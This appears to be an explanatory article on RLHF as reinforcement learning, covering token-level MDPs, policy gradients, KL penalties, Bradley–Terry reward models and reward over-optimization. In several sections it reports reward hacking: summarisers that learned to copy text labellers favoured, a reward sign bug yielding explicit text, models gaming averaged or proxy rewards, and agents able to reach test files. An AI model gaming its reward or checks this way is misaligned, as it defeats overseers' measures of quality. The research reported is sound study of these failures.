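# Language model post-training as reinforcement learning from human preferences, and the preservation of earlier abilities

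## What does reinforcement learning assume, and what does a language model bring to it?

Reinforcement learning from human preferences, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a language model after its main training. People compare responses that the model has written and choose the better one. Developers train a second network to predict these choices, then train the language model to write responses that the second network scores higher. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT in 2022, and many other developers have used it since.

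The mathematics of this training comes from reinforcement learning, which studies agents acting in an environment, such as a program playing a video game or a controller heating a room. A language model fits this description only loosely, because when it writes an answer it has no environment beyond its own text, and nothing outside that text supplies a score. Before this training begins, the model can also already write grammatically, recall facts, do arithmetic and often use several languages. Training toward a new score can damage these abilities, and much research on the method concerns how to prevent that.

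### Language models and the stages of their training

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

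p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "cat" 0.02 after "The", and "sat" 0.2 after "The cat", then "The cat sat" has probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0004. The model writes by drawing a token from its distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. Given a prompt x, multiplying the token probabilities in the same way gives every possible response y a probability, π(y | x).

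In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is trained on a vast amount of text, billions or trillions of examples according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At each position, its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Some developers now add a further phase, mid-training, after pretraining (*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues text. For example, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

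Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by applying the same next-token loss to example responses, so that the model learns to imitate them. Preference training comes next and uses judgments of which response is better. Many developers also add reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Post-training refers to all training after pretraining.

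The order of the stages and the amount of data vary. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 example responses, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that real systems merge, interleave or repeat the stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, reports that developers training models for reasoning or agent work often skip preference training and go straight to verifiable rewards.

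Pretraining has usually taken most of the compute. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model at 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. He says light post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do, but he doubts this holds for the newest models, whose post-training has grown quickly.

### The Markov decision process

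Reinforcement learning problems are usually described as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability p(s′ | s, a) and returns a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because one can always enlarge the state to include the entire past, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

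Lambert illustrates the parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, say 65°F, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The transitions are the changes in temperature, which depend on the room's physics as well as the heater. The policy, π(a | s), gives each action a probability in each state. At the start the policy is random and the temperature swings. After many rounds of trial and error, the policy settles on turning the heater on when the room is cold.

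One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The agent's aim is the return, the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward. A thermostat with γ = 0 in a room at 60°F would gain nothing by switching on the heater, because one step of heating would not bring the room into the rewarded temperature range.

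Chance enters twice, through the policy's choices and through the environment's responses. The probability of a whole episode is therefore a product of both:

p(episode) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The expected return is the average return over all episodes, weighted by their probabilities, and the best policy maximizes it.

### The policy gradient

Improving a neural network policy means finding which way to move its parameters to raise the expected return. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the expected return is an average, over sampled episodes, of the return times the gradient of log p(episode). The logarithm turns the product above into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the transitions do not depend on the policy's parameters, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's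 terms remain. The agent can therefore learn from samples without a model of the environment's transitions, which are usually unknown.

The resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. With a refinement that almost everyone uses, its update is:

change in parameters ∝ Σₜ (Gₜ − b) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onward, ∇ denotes the gradient, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the average return from that state. The difference Gₜ − b estimates the advantage of the action. Suppose the thermostat at 65°F usually gets a return of 10. If it tries "on" and gets 14, the advantage is +4, and the update raises the log-probability of "on" in that state. If it tries "off" and gets 6, the advantage is −4, and the log-probability of "off" falls. Without the baseline, both updates would raise the log-probability of the action tried, because both returns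 are positive. The update for "on" would be larger, but the policy would come to favor "on" reliably only over many samples. The baseline reduces this noise without changing the average update, because the probabilities of all actions must sum to one, so equal pushes on all of them cancel.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) applied REINFORCE to text in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* and noted that it closely resembles ordinary next-word prediction. The word the model sampled takes the place of the correct word, and the advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers that word's probability, and how strongly. Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of tokens from an outside source.

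### Measuring how far a model has moved

Nothing in the policy gradient limits how far repeated updates carry the policy from where it began. To measure that distance, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(outcome) × log[P(outcome) / Q(outcome)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it changes when P and Q trade places. Take a model that, before training, answers a certain greeting in English half the time and in French half the time. This frozen earlier version is the reference model. Training shifts the balance to 90% English. With the trained model first, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. With the reference first, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51. The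 gap widens as French disappears:

| Trained model, English / French | KL(trained ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

The values differ because each is an average weighted by the distribution named first. If the trained model never answers in French, French has no weight in the middle column, and the value there is at most 0.69 nats. In the right-hand column, French keeps the weight of one half that the reference model gives it, so the value grows without limit as the trained model's probability of answering in French approaches zero. Murphy calls minimising the middle quantity "mode seeking", since it lets a model settle on a few of the things the target distribution contains, and minimising the right-hand one "mode covering". He adds that mode covering can help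 prevent a tuned model from losing diversity and some of its original capabilities. Preference training usually uses the middle quantity as its penalty, with the trained model named first.

### From Atari games to text

Researchers had tried learning from human judgments for years, mostly on small problems, before *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to modern neural networks. The paper changed only the source of the reward in the classical setup. Its agents played Atari games or moved simulated robots in a physics engine, and the simulator still determined what happened when a joint bent or a paddle moved. People watched pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip. A network learned to predict their choices, and its output served as the reward.

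Robot simulations often end an episode when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings so that agents couldn't infer the task from the simulator. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward on eight simulated control tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents matched or beat training on the true reward in some of the seven games but fell short in others, and in Qbert they never got past the first level. The more telling demonstration was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward function, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

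In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to human preference comparisons. Their agents, still trained in a simulator, did better than pure imitation on seven of nine games.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then applied the method to text, which also removed the need for a simulator. When GPT-2 writes a token, the token is added to the text, so there is no physics to compute. In two of the tasks, the model had to continue passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, 24 tokens at a time. People chose the best of four continuations, and 5,000 such choices were enough for evaluators to prefer the tuned model to the original in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

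Training for summarisation used 60,000 human choices and gave a more doubtful result. The models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the article and skipping irrelevant openings. The labellers liked these summaries better than ones written by people, but no better than the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, which would have rewarded the models for copying.

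### A policy that starts out capable

The 2017 agents started with randomly initialised policies, which produced the first clips that people compared. This does not work for text. A random policy over GPT-2's vocabulary chooses among roughly 10¹¹³ continuations of 24 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish, and if every sample is equally bad, the advantages carry no information. Ranzato and colleagues ran into this problem in 2015, when they trained models to write summaries, translations and captions with computed scores as the reward. They never got REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time when they started from a random policy.

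The remedy was to train the model on next-word prediction first, then introduce reinforcement learning gradually, beginning with the last few words of each sentence. A trained model effectively chooses the next word from about 50 candidates, while one with random weights chooses from 10,000. Starting from the trained model made the reward useful, and translation scores on the standard BLEU measure rose from 17.7 to 20.7.

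Ziegler and colleagues likewise started with a pretrained GPT-2 as the policy, further trained on books for the style tasks. Lambert lists starting from a pretrained model among the main differences between standard reinforcement learning and the version for language models. A random thermostat policy has no skills to lose, but GPT-2 could already write grammatical English and keep to a subject, and a score for cheerfulness measures neither ability. Ziegler and colleagues expected that optimizing such a score without constraint would make the text incoherent, so they subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. For the style tasks, they relied on that penalty, rather than on human judgments, to keep the writing coherent and on topic.

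## What are the states, actions and transitions when a model writes text?

The state of a half-written response is the text so far, so text needs no simulator. The action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard formulation, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defined nearly the same process. The table compares this process with the thermostat.

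| Part | Thermostat | Language model writing a response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The room's temperature at the start | A prompt drawn from a dataset |
| State | The current temperature | The prompt plus the tokens written so far |
| Action | Heater on or off | One token from the vocabulary |
| Transition | Depends on the heater and the room's physics | Append the token, with certainty |
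| End of episode | A time limit | An end-of-sequence token or a length limit |
| Reward | 1 at each step near the target temperature | Usually one score at the end, and 0 before it |
| Discount factor | Usually below 1 | 1 |

The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, so the model can stop at any step. The policy therefore largely determines when an episode ends, whereas in most reinforcement learning the environment does, and the typical episode length can change during training. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, assume that every response ends eventually, and note that a maximum length guarantees this in practice. Some developers make that maximum part of the task. Yang and colleagues describe a method, ThinkPrune, that gives zero reward to any response over a cutoff and lowers the cutoff from round to round.

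A response always ends, so its return is finite without discounting. A discount factor below 1 would favor short answers. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.79 at the start of a 24-token response and less than 0.01 at the start of a 500-token one. Yang and colleagues say that nearly all training frameworks therefore use γ = 1, but they think a lower value might be worth trying as a simple way to control length.

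### A tree with three tokens

Take a model whose vocabulary has only three tokens: "yes", "no" and an end token. The prompt is "Is it raining?" and the limit is two tokens. The possible responses form a tree, with the policy's probability for each token in brackets:

- "yes" (0.6)
  - end (0.8): the response "yes", with probability 0.48
  - "yes" (0.1): the response "yes yes", cut off by the limit, 0.06
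  - "no" (0.1): "yes no", cut off, 0.06
- "no" (0.3)
  - end (0.7): "no", 0.21
  - "yes" (0.1): "no yes", cut off, 0.03
  - "no" (0.2): "no no", cut off, 0.06
- end (0.1): an empty response, 0.10

The tree has ten states: the prompt, two unfinished responses and seven finished ones. Suppose it is raining, and a scorer gives 1 to "yes", 0.5 to "yes yes" and 0 to everything else. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) defines the value of a state as the average final reward from that state on, if the model keeps its current policy. After "yes", the value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. After "no", it is 0. At the prompt, it is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. The advantage of choosing "yes" first is 0.85 − 0.51 = +0.34, while the advantage of choosing "no" or stopping at once is −0.51. Training on these rewards makes the "yes" branch more likely and the other two less likely.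 It does not change the shape of the tree, which depends only on the vocabulary and the length limit.

A real tree is too large to draw. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, each book excerpt was 32 to 64 tokens long and formed the root of a tree with 50,257²⁴, or about 7 × 10¹¹², possible 24-token continuations. Even if only 50 tokens were plausible at each step, there would be 6 × 10⁴⁰. Training covered 2 million episodes, each a single path through one of these trees. Vocabularies have since grown, to about 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3. Some systems reduce the number of choices by masking tokens that would break a required format, such as tokens that would spell the name of a nonexistent function.

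Nobody can enumerate all the possible responses, so the reward gives information only about the prompts in the dataset and the paths the model samples from them. But the same parameters also set the model's probabilities in every other state. None of the book excerpts was an arithmetic question, so no reward in those runs measured whether the model could still answer one.

### What follows from deterministic transitions

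A transition is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. For text, every transition probability in the formula for an episode is therefore 1, and the formula shrinks to

p(episode) = p(x) × π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … = p(x) × π(y | x)

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have to learn how the environment works before it can plan. A language model doesn't have to learn this, because adding "sat" to "The cat" always gives "The cat sat". These predictable transitions also save computation. A model must write its tokens one at a time, but once a response exists, every state along the way is known, and a single pass through the network gives the probabilities of all its tokens, as Han and Hu point out.

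All the randomness in text generation comes from the policy, because the chosen token determines the next state. A thermostat's transitions are less predictable, since turning the heater on at 65°F may bring the room to 66°F or 67°F a minute later, depending on the draughts. A model that always chose its most probable token would give the same response to the same prompt each time. Developers control the amount of randomness with a sampling temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.7 for the style tasks, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

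In large systems, the policy that writes the text can differ slightly from the one being trained. Developers often use one program to generate responses and another to compute updates, and Han and Hu note that the two can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical parameters. Algorithms correct for this by reweighting each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. These ratios multiply over a whole response, so small differences grow. For example, a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000.

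Each state also contains its entire history, so the Markov property holds automatically. Only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to a given partial response, whereas a room can reach 65°F by warming up or cooling down. Once two responses differ in one token, they never share a state again, even if they express the same thing. When a context is long, developers sometimes shorten the state by dropping the oldest tokens or replacing earlier turns of a conversation with a summary. Different histories can then lead to the same state, and that state may lack useful information.

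Finally, one can return to any partial response by feeding its tokens back into the model, whereas it is hard to put a physical robot back in the middle of a fall. *VinePPO* (2024) uses this on mathematics problems. It estimates how promising a partial solution is by having the model finish it several times and averaging the rewards. The usual approach trains a second network to predict that average. In the toy tree, the average over many restarts from "yes" would be close to 0.85.

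Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, choose the restart point more carefully. Their method has the model identify the first wrong step in a failed solution, then samples several new continuations from just before it. Only the new tokens are used in the update. This gave better results across ten reasoning benchmarks than group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each relative to the group. On a coding benchmark, the model learned two to three times as fast as with GRPO. The gain depends on finding the right step. The model corrected itself nearly twice as often when the text before the restart contained no errors.

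### What "no environment" means

Researchers often describe preference training as lacking an environment. Lambert lists "No state transitions exist" among its differences from standard reinforcement learning, and Lambert and Calandra (2023) write in *The Alignment Ceiling* that it does not have an environment in the canonical form. Lambert is counting the whole response as one action, which ends the episode, so there is no next state. A table can still include a row for transitions if each token counts as an action. Each step then has a transition, but it only adds the model's latest token to the text.

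Either way, no outside process affects the text while the model writes. When the model writes "Paris", the only change is that "Paris" is added to the end of its text. A thermostat, by comparison, turns on the heater and then measures how much the room has warmed.

The prompts and the score still come from outside the model. Developers choose the prompts, and the model's response to one does not affect which comes next, whereas in a game each move affects the next position. If a prompt contains several turns of a conversation, those turns are fixed text, and the episode ends before a user can reply to the new response. The scorer, which in preference training is a model fitted to human choices, scores only complete responses.

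Some authors instead use a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the true state is hidden and the agent must act on what it has observed so far. Lambert and Calandra define the observation as the history of tokens and do not specify what the hidden state contains. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, use the same definition and hold that language requires it. Their broader discussion suggests one reason, which is that people's preferences shift over time and depend on circumstances that the text does not record. For example, someone who asks for a short summary has a reader and a purpose in mind that the prompt may not mention.

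For a single response, the choice between the two versions doesn't affect training. The policy receives the same tokens in both, it gets no new information about the hidden state as it writes, and the reward model scores only the prompt and the response. The hidden state matters once the model can get more information about it, for example by asking the user a question.

### Conversations, tools and agents

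Lambert gives the example of a model asked for the 50th Fibonacci number. The model writes a short program between two markers that flag it as code. An outside system runs the program and inserts the output, 12586269025, into the text, and the model continues from there. The program consists of ordinary tokens, so writing it involves the same kind of action as writing any other text. The model does not choose a tool's output and may not predict it. For example, a program might crash, or a search might return nothing useful.

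Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, build this into the token-level process. The next state is still the old text plus one token, except when the model ends its turn. At that point a user's message or a tool's output arrives, and the transition is random. If a₁ is everything the model writes in its first turn and o₁ is what comes back, the probability of an episode is

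p(episode) = p(x) × π(a₁ | x) × p(o₁ | x, a₁) × π(a₂ | x, a₁, o₁) × …

This has the same alternating form as the thermostat's episodes. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) describes the language model as the policy inside a process whose state changes over turns. The policy gradient again has no transition terms, and developers correspondingly leave tool outputs out of the loss. The model then learns when to run a program and how to use the result, without being trained to predict what the interpreter will print.

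In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent asked to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off all the others. The state includes the actual alarm settings, which are hidden from the agent except for what its tools report. Reading the list of alarms adds text but changes no alarm. Turning off two alarms in either order leaves the same settings, so different paths can lead to the same external state, which cannot happen with text alone. The settings can also be checked before the episode ends. An attempt that moves the alarm but leaves one of the others on fails, but it gets further than one that only reads the list. Ma and colleagues rerun the task's checks after each turn and reward the change in the fraction passed.

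Unlike a model that only writes text, an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file may be unable to go back and try something else. Oh and colleagues give this as one reason why estimating values by repeated continuation is often infeasible for agents. An agent's transitions are also not known in advance, so models that imitate them become useful again. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to simulate the environments in which agents learn to use tools. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses learned models of the environment to evaluate agents.

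Some mathematical results also depend on deterministic transitions. Rafailov and colleagues consider a model that generates only text and has reached the optimum of training with a KL penalty. They show that comparing the probabilities that this model and the reference model give to each token recovers the total reward of a response exactly, up to a constant for each prompt. Oh and colleagues show that this fails when tool outputs are random, because the total then also includes the values of states along the way, which cannot be recovered from the two models' probabilities. The comparison still gives the advantage of each token.

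Discounting might have a role for agents, which can take dozens of turns that each cost time and money. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets γ to 1 for preference training and strictly between 0 and 1 for agents. However, Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes on AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve several applications, and found that returns without discounting worked better at every size, which is evidence against discounting by default. With γ = 0.95 per turn, success on the twentieth turn is worth only 0.38 at the first. Discounting made the attempts shorter but reduced success on harder tasks, which tend to need more turns.

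GiGPO, an earlier method with a default discount factor of 0.95, completed 57% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test with the largest model, while GRPO completed 75%. Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the discount. *Democratizing Tool Learning* also replaces the discounted return with the final reward alone. Attempts end in both cases, so the return stays finite without a discount. An agent that worked indefinitely and kept collecting rewards would need a discount or some other way to keep the total finite.

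## How do human preferences take the place of the environment's reward?

Preference training takes its reward from human choices because a quality like the cheerfulness of a paragraph has no built-in score, unlike performance in an Atari game. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, people choose the best, and a reward model learns to score the chosen ones higher. Its scores then serve as the reward for new responses.

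People judge only a small share of what the policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human choices for a task but trained each policy on 2 million responses, so the reward model had to score many responses that nobody had read. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. The pretrained model can already process language, so the labels only have to teach it what people prefer.

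Labellers can choose the best response without sharing a rating scale. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 instead, two good labellers often used the scale differently, many ratings bunched at values such as 7 and 8, and labellers shifted their standards as the policy changed.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison produces a choice, and the reward model produces numbers, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

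P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The loss for one comparison is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the person chose it | Loss if the person chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
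| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each comparison pushes the score gap toward the person's choice with a force of 1 − P. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 73 prefer A. At a gap of 1, each of the 73 pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27, and each of the other 27 pushes it down with a force of 0.73. These totals are equal, so the gap stays at 1. The gap reflects how reliably people choose A, which can differ from how much better A is. For example, a small improvement that everyone notices gets a larger gap than a big one that only half the labellers notice.

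The model also assumes that gaps in score add up. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and the model predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. But in a real group, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and giving each response a single score can't represent those preferences.

### Only differences count

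If two responses have scores of 3 and 1, the model predicts an 88% preference for the first. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss. The added amount can vary from prompt to prompt, because labellers never compare responses to different prompts. The data therefore determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt.

Scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 4 for a poem and 2 for an answer about taxes does not mean that the poem is better. A high score also does not mean that a response is good, because the labeller has to choose one even if all the responses contain false statements, and the label records only that the labeller preferred it to the others.

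Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the policy gradient, because subtracting a baseline for each prompt removes it. Rewards of 8 and 6 have an average of 7 and give advantages of +1 and −1, the same as rewards of 3 and 1. The constant does matter when developers combine the reward model's scores with a reward from another source. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. This worked as a penalty because they had first shifted and scaled the reward model so that the original model's responses had mean 0 and variance 1. If the mean had been −5, a score of −1 would have been above average and would have encouraged those continuations.

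The size of the gaps between scores matters, unlike the zero point. Doubling every score would raise a predicted preference from 73% to 88%, and it would give the reward more weight relative to anything that developers subtract from it, such as a KL penalty.

### The first full case

Ziegler and colleagues were the first to apply the whole procedure to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their labellers chose the best of four responses because reading each prompt took time, and offering more options made better use of that time. Extended to four options, the Bradley–Terry rule gives each response a probability equal to the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. If the scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, people are predicted to choose the responses 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time.

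"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" first tested its method on a task where the true reward was known. A classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labellers and always chose the continuation it rated more positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, the policy scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's output. The style tasks, which used human labels, needed fewer. Models trained with 20,000 labels won only 52% of comparisons on cheerfulness and 53% on description against models trained with 5,000.

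The labels were noisy. When choosing among four continuations on the cheerfulness task, two labellers agreed 38% of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts they agreed 46% of the time, and random choice would give 25%. The researchers agreed with one another 62% and 61% of the time on the two tasks. Even people who shared an understanding of the tasks often disagreed, so some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Collecting more labels can average out this kind of noise, but not a habit that many labellers share.

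Ziegler and colleagues used human preferences to fine-tune GPT-2 for summarisation, and the resulting "smart copiers" copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 in each case for the original GPT-2. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles, which suggests that they habitually favoured copied text. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted. A reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would have had the same fault.

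They also tested where the compared responses should come from. In offline collection, every response came from the original model. In online collection, labellers kept judging responses from the current policy, and the reward model was retrained 19 times. The two did equally well for style. For summaries, labellers preferred the online model on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). Online collection was harder to run. A bug in any part stopped everything, and by the time a careless labeller was caught, some of that person's choices had already been used in training. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a batch of labels, training the policy with the reward model fixed, then collecting another batch from the new policy.

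### Environments, verifiers and preference models

Reinforcement learning can take its reward from an environment, from a verifier that checks the result, or from a model of human preferences. These sources differ in who controls the reward and in what the reward fails to measure.

| | Environment | Verifier | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Points in an Atari game | A program that compares a final answer with the correct one, or runs tests | A network trained on people's choices |
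| Who can change the reward | The makers of the game or simulator | The developers who write the check, and sometimes an agent that can reach the test files | Labellers, through their choices; developers, through instructions, data and retraining |
| What it does not measure | Anything that earns no points | How the model reached the answer, and how well it reads | Faults that labellers overlook, and whether the best response is good enough |
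| Where it stops being reliable | Where points and the intended task come apart | Where a wrong solution can pass | On responses unlike those that people compared |

Developers can also change a reward by accident. A coding error in Ziegler and colleagues' system reversed the sign of the reward while the team slept. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only such text, whatever the prompt. The text stayed fluent because the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty.

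An environment or a verifier applies the same rule to every outcome, however unusual, but a reward model trained on human preferences has to extrapolate from the responses people compared. Training moves the policy away from those responses. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the resulting error is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy's responses diverge from those data.

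For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a reward model is exact except on one kind of response, which it scores 0.5 too high. If that kind makes up 1% of the reward model's training data, the root-mean-square error on those data is only 0.05. If the policy then writes that kind of response half the time, the average error is 0.25, five times as large. The policy gradient moves the policy in this direction because it makes overrated responses more likely. If the policy writes something that never occurred in the reward model's training data, the theorem gives no limit on the error.

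Verifiers have a milder version of the problem. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using a rule to check the answers. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell slightly to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest questions, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9% over the same periods. The rule checked each answer correctly, but the reward was an average over questions, so the model could raise it by improving on easy questions while getting worse on hard ones.

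### Over-optimization

If training continues long enough against an imperfect reward model, the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, which is called over-optimization. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy gets high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

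Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

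R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, after the policy has moved about 7 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to about 20 nats. Larger proxy models had a lower β and almost the same α, so they allowed more optimization before quality fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

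Gao and colleagues identify two mechanisms. The first is noise. If a proxy score is true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Selecting for high scores then raises quality less than it raises the score, but more selection still improves quality, so this noise cannot explain the decline. The second is extrapolation. Suppose longer answers were always better among the responses people compared. The reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues expect the second mechanism to cause most of the decline.

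Newer work finds the same pattern. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a half-billion-parameter model against a proxy that agreed with a held-out reward model on 85.7% of pairs. Under GRPO, the held-out score peaked 1.27 above its starting value, when the proxy score had risen by 2.80, and fell with further training. Because the two scores come from different networks, this fall is better evidence of over-optimization than the size of the gap between them.

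More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were proportional to that quantity, doubling the gain available from 600 comparisons would take 600⁴ comparisons, about 130 billion. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, because a plain logarithm fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well. The experiment picked or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

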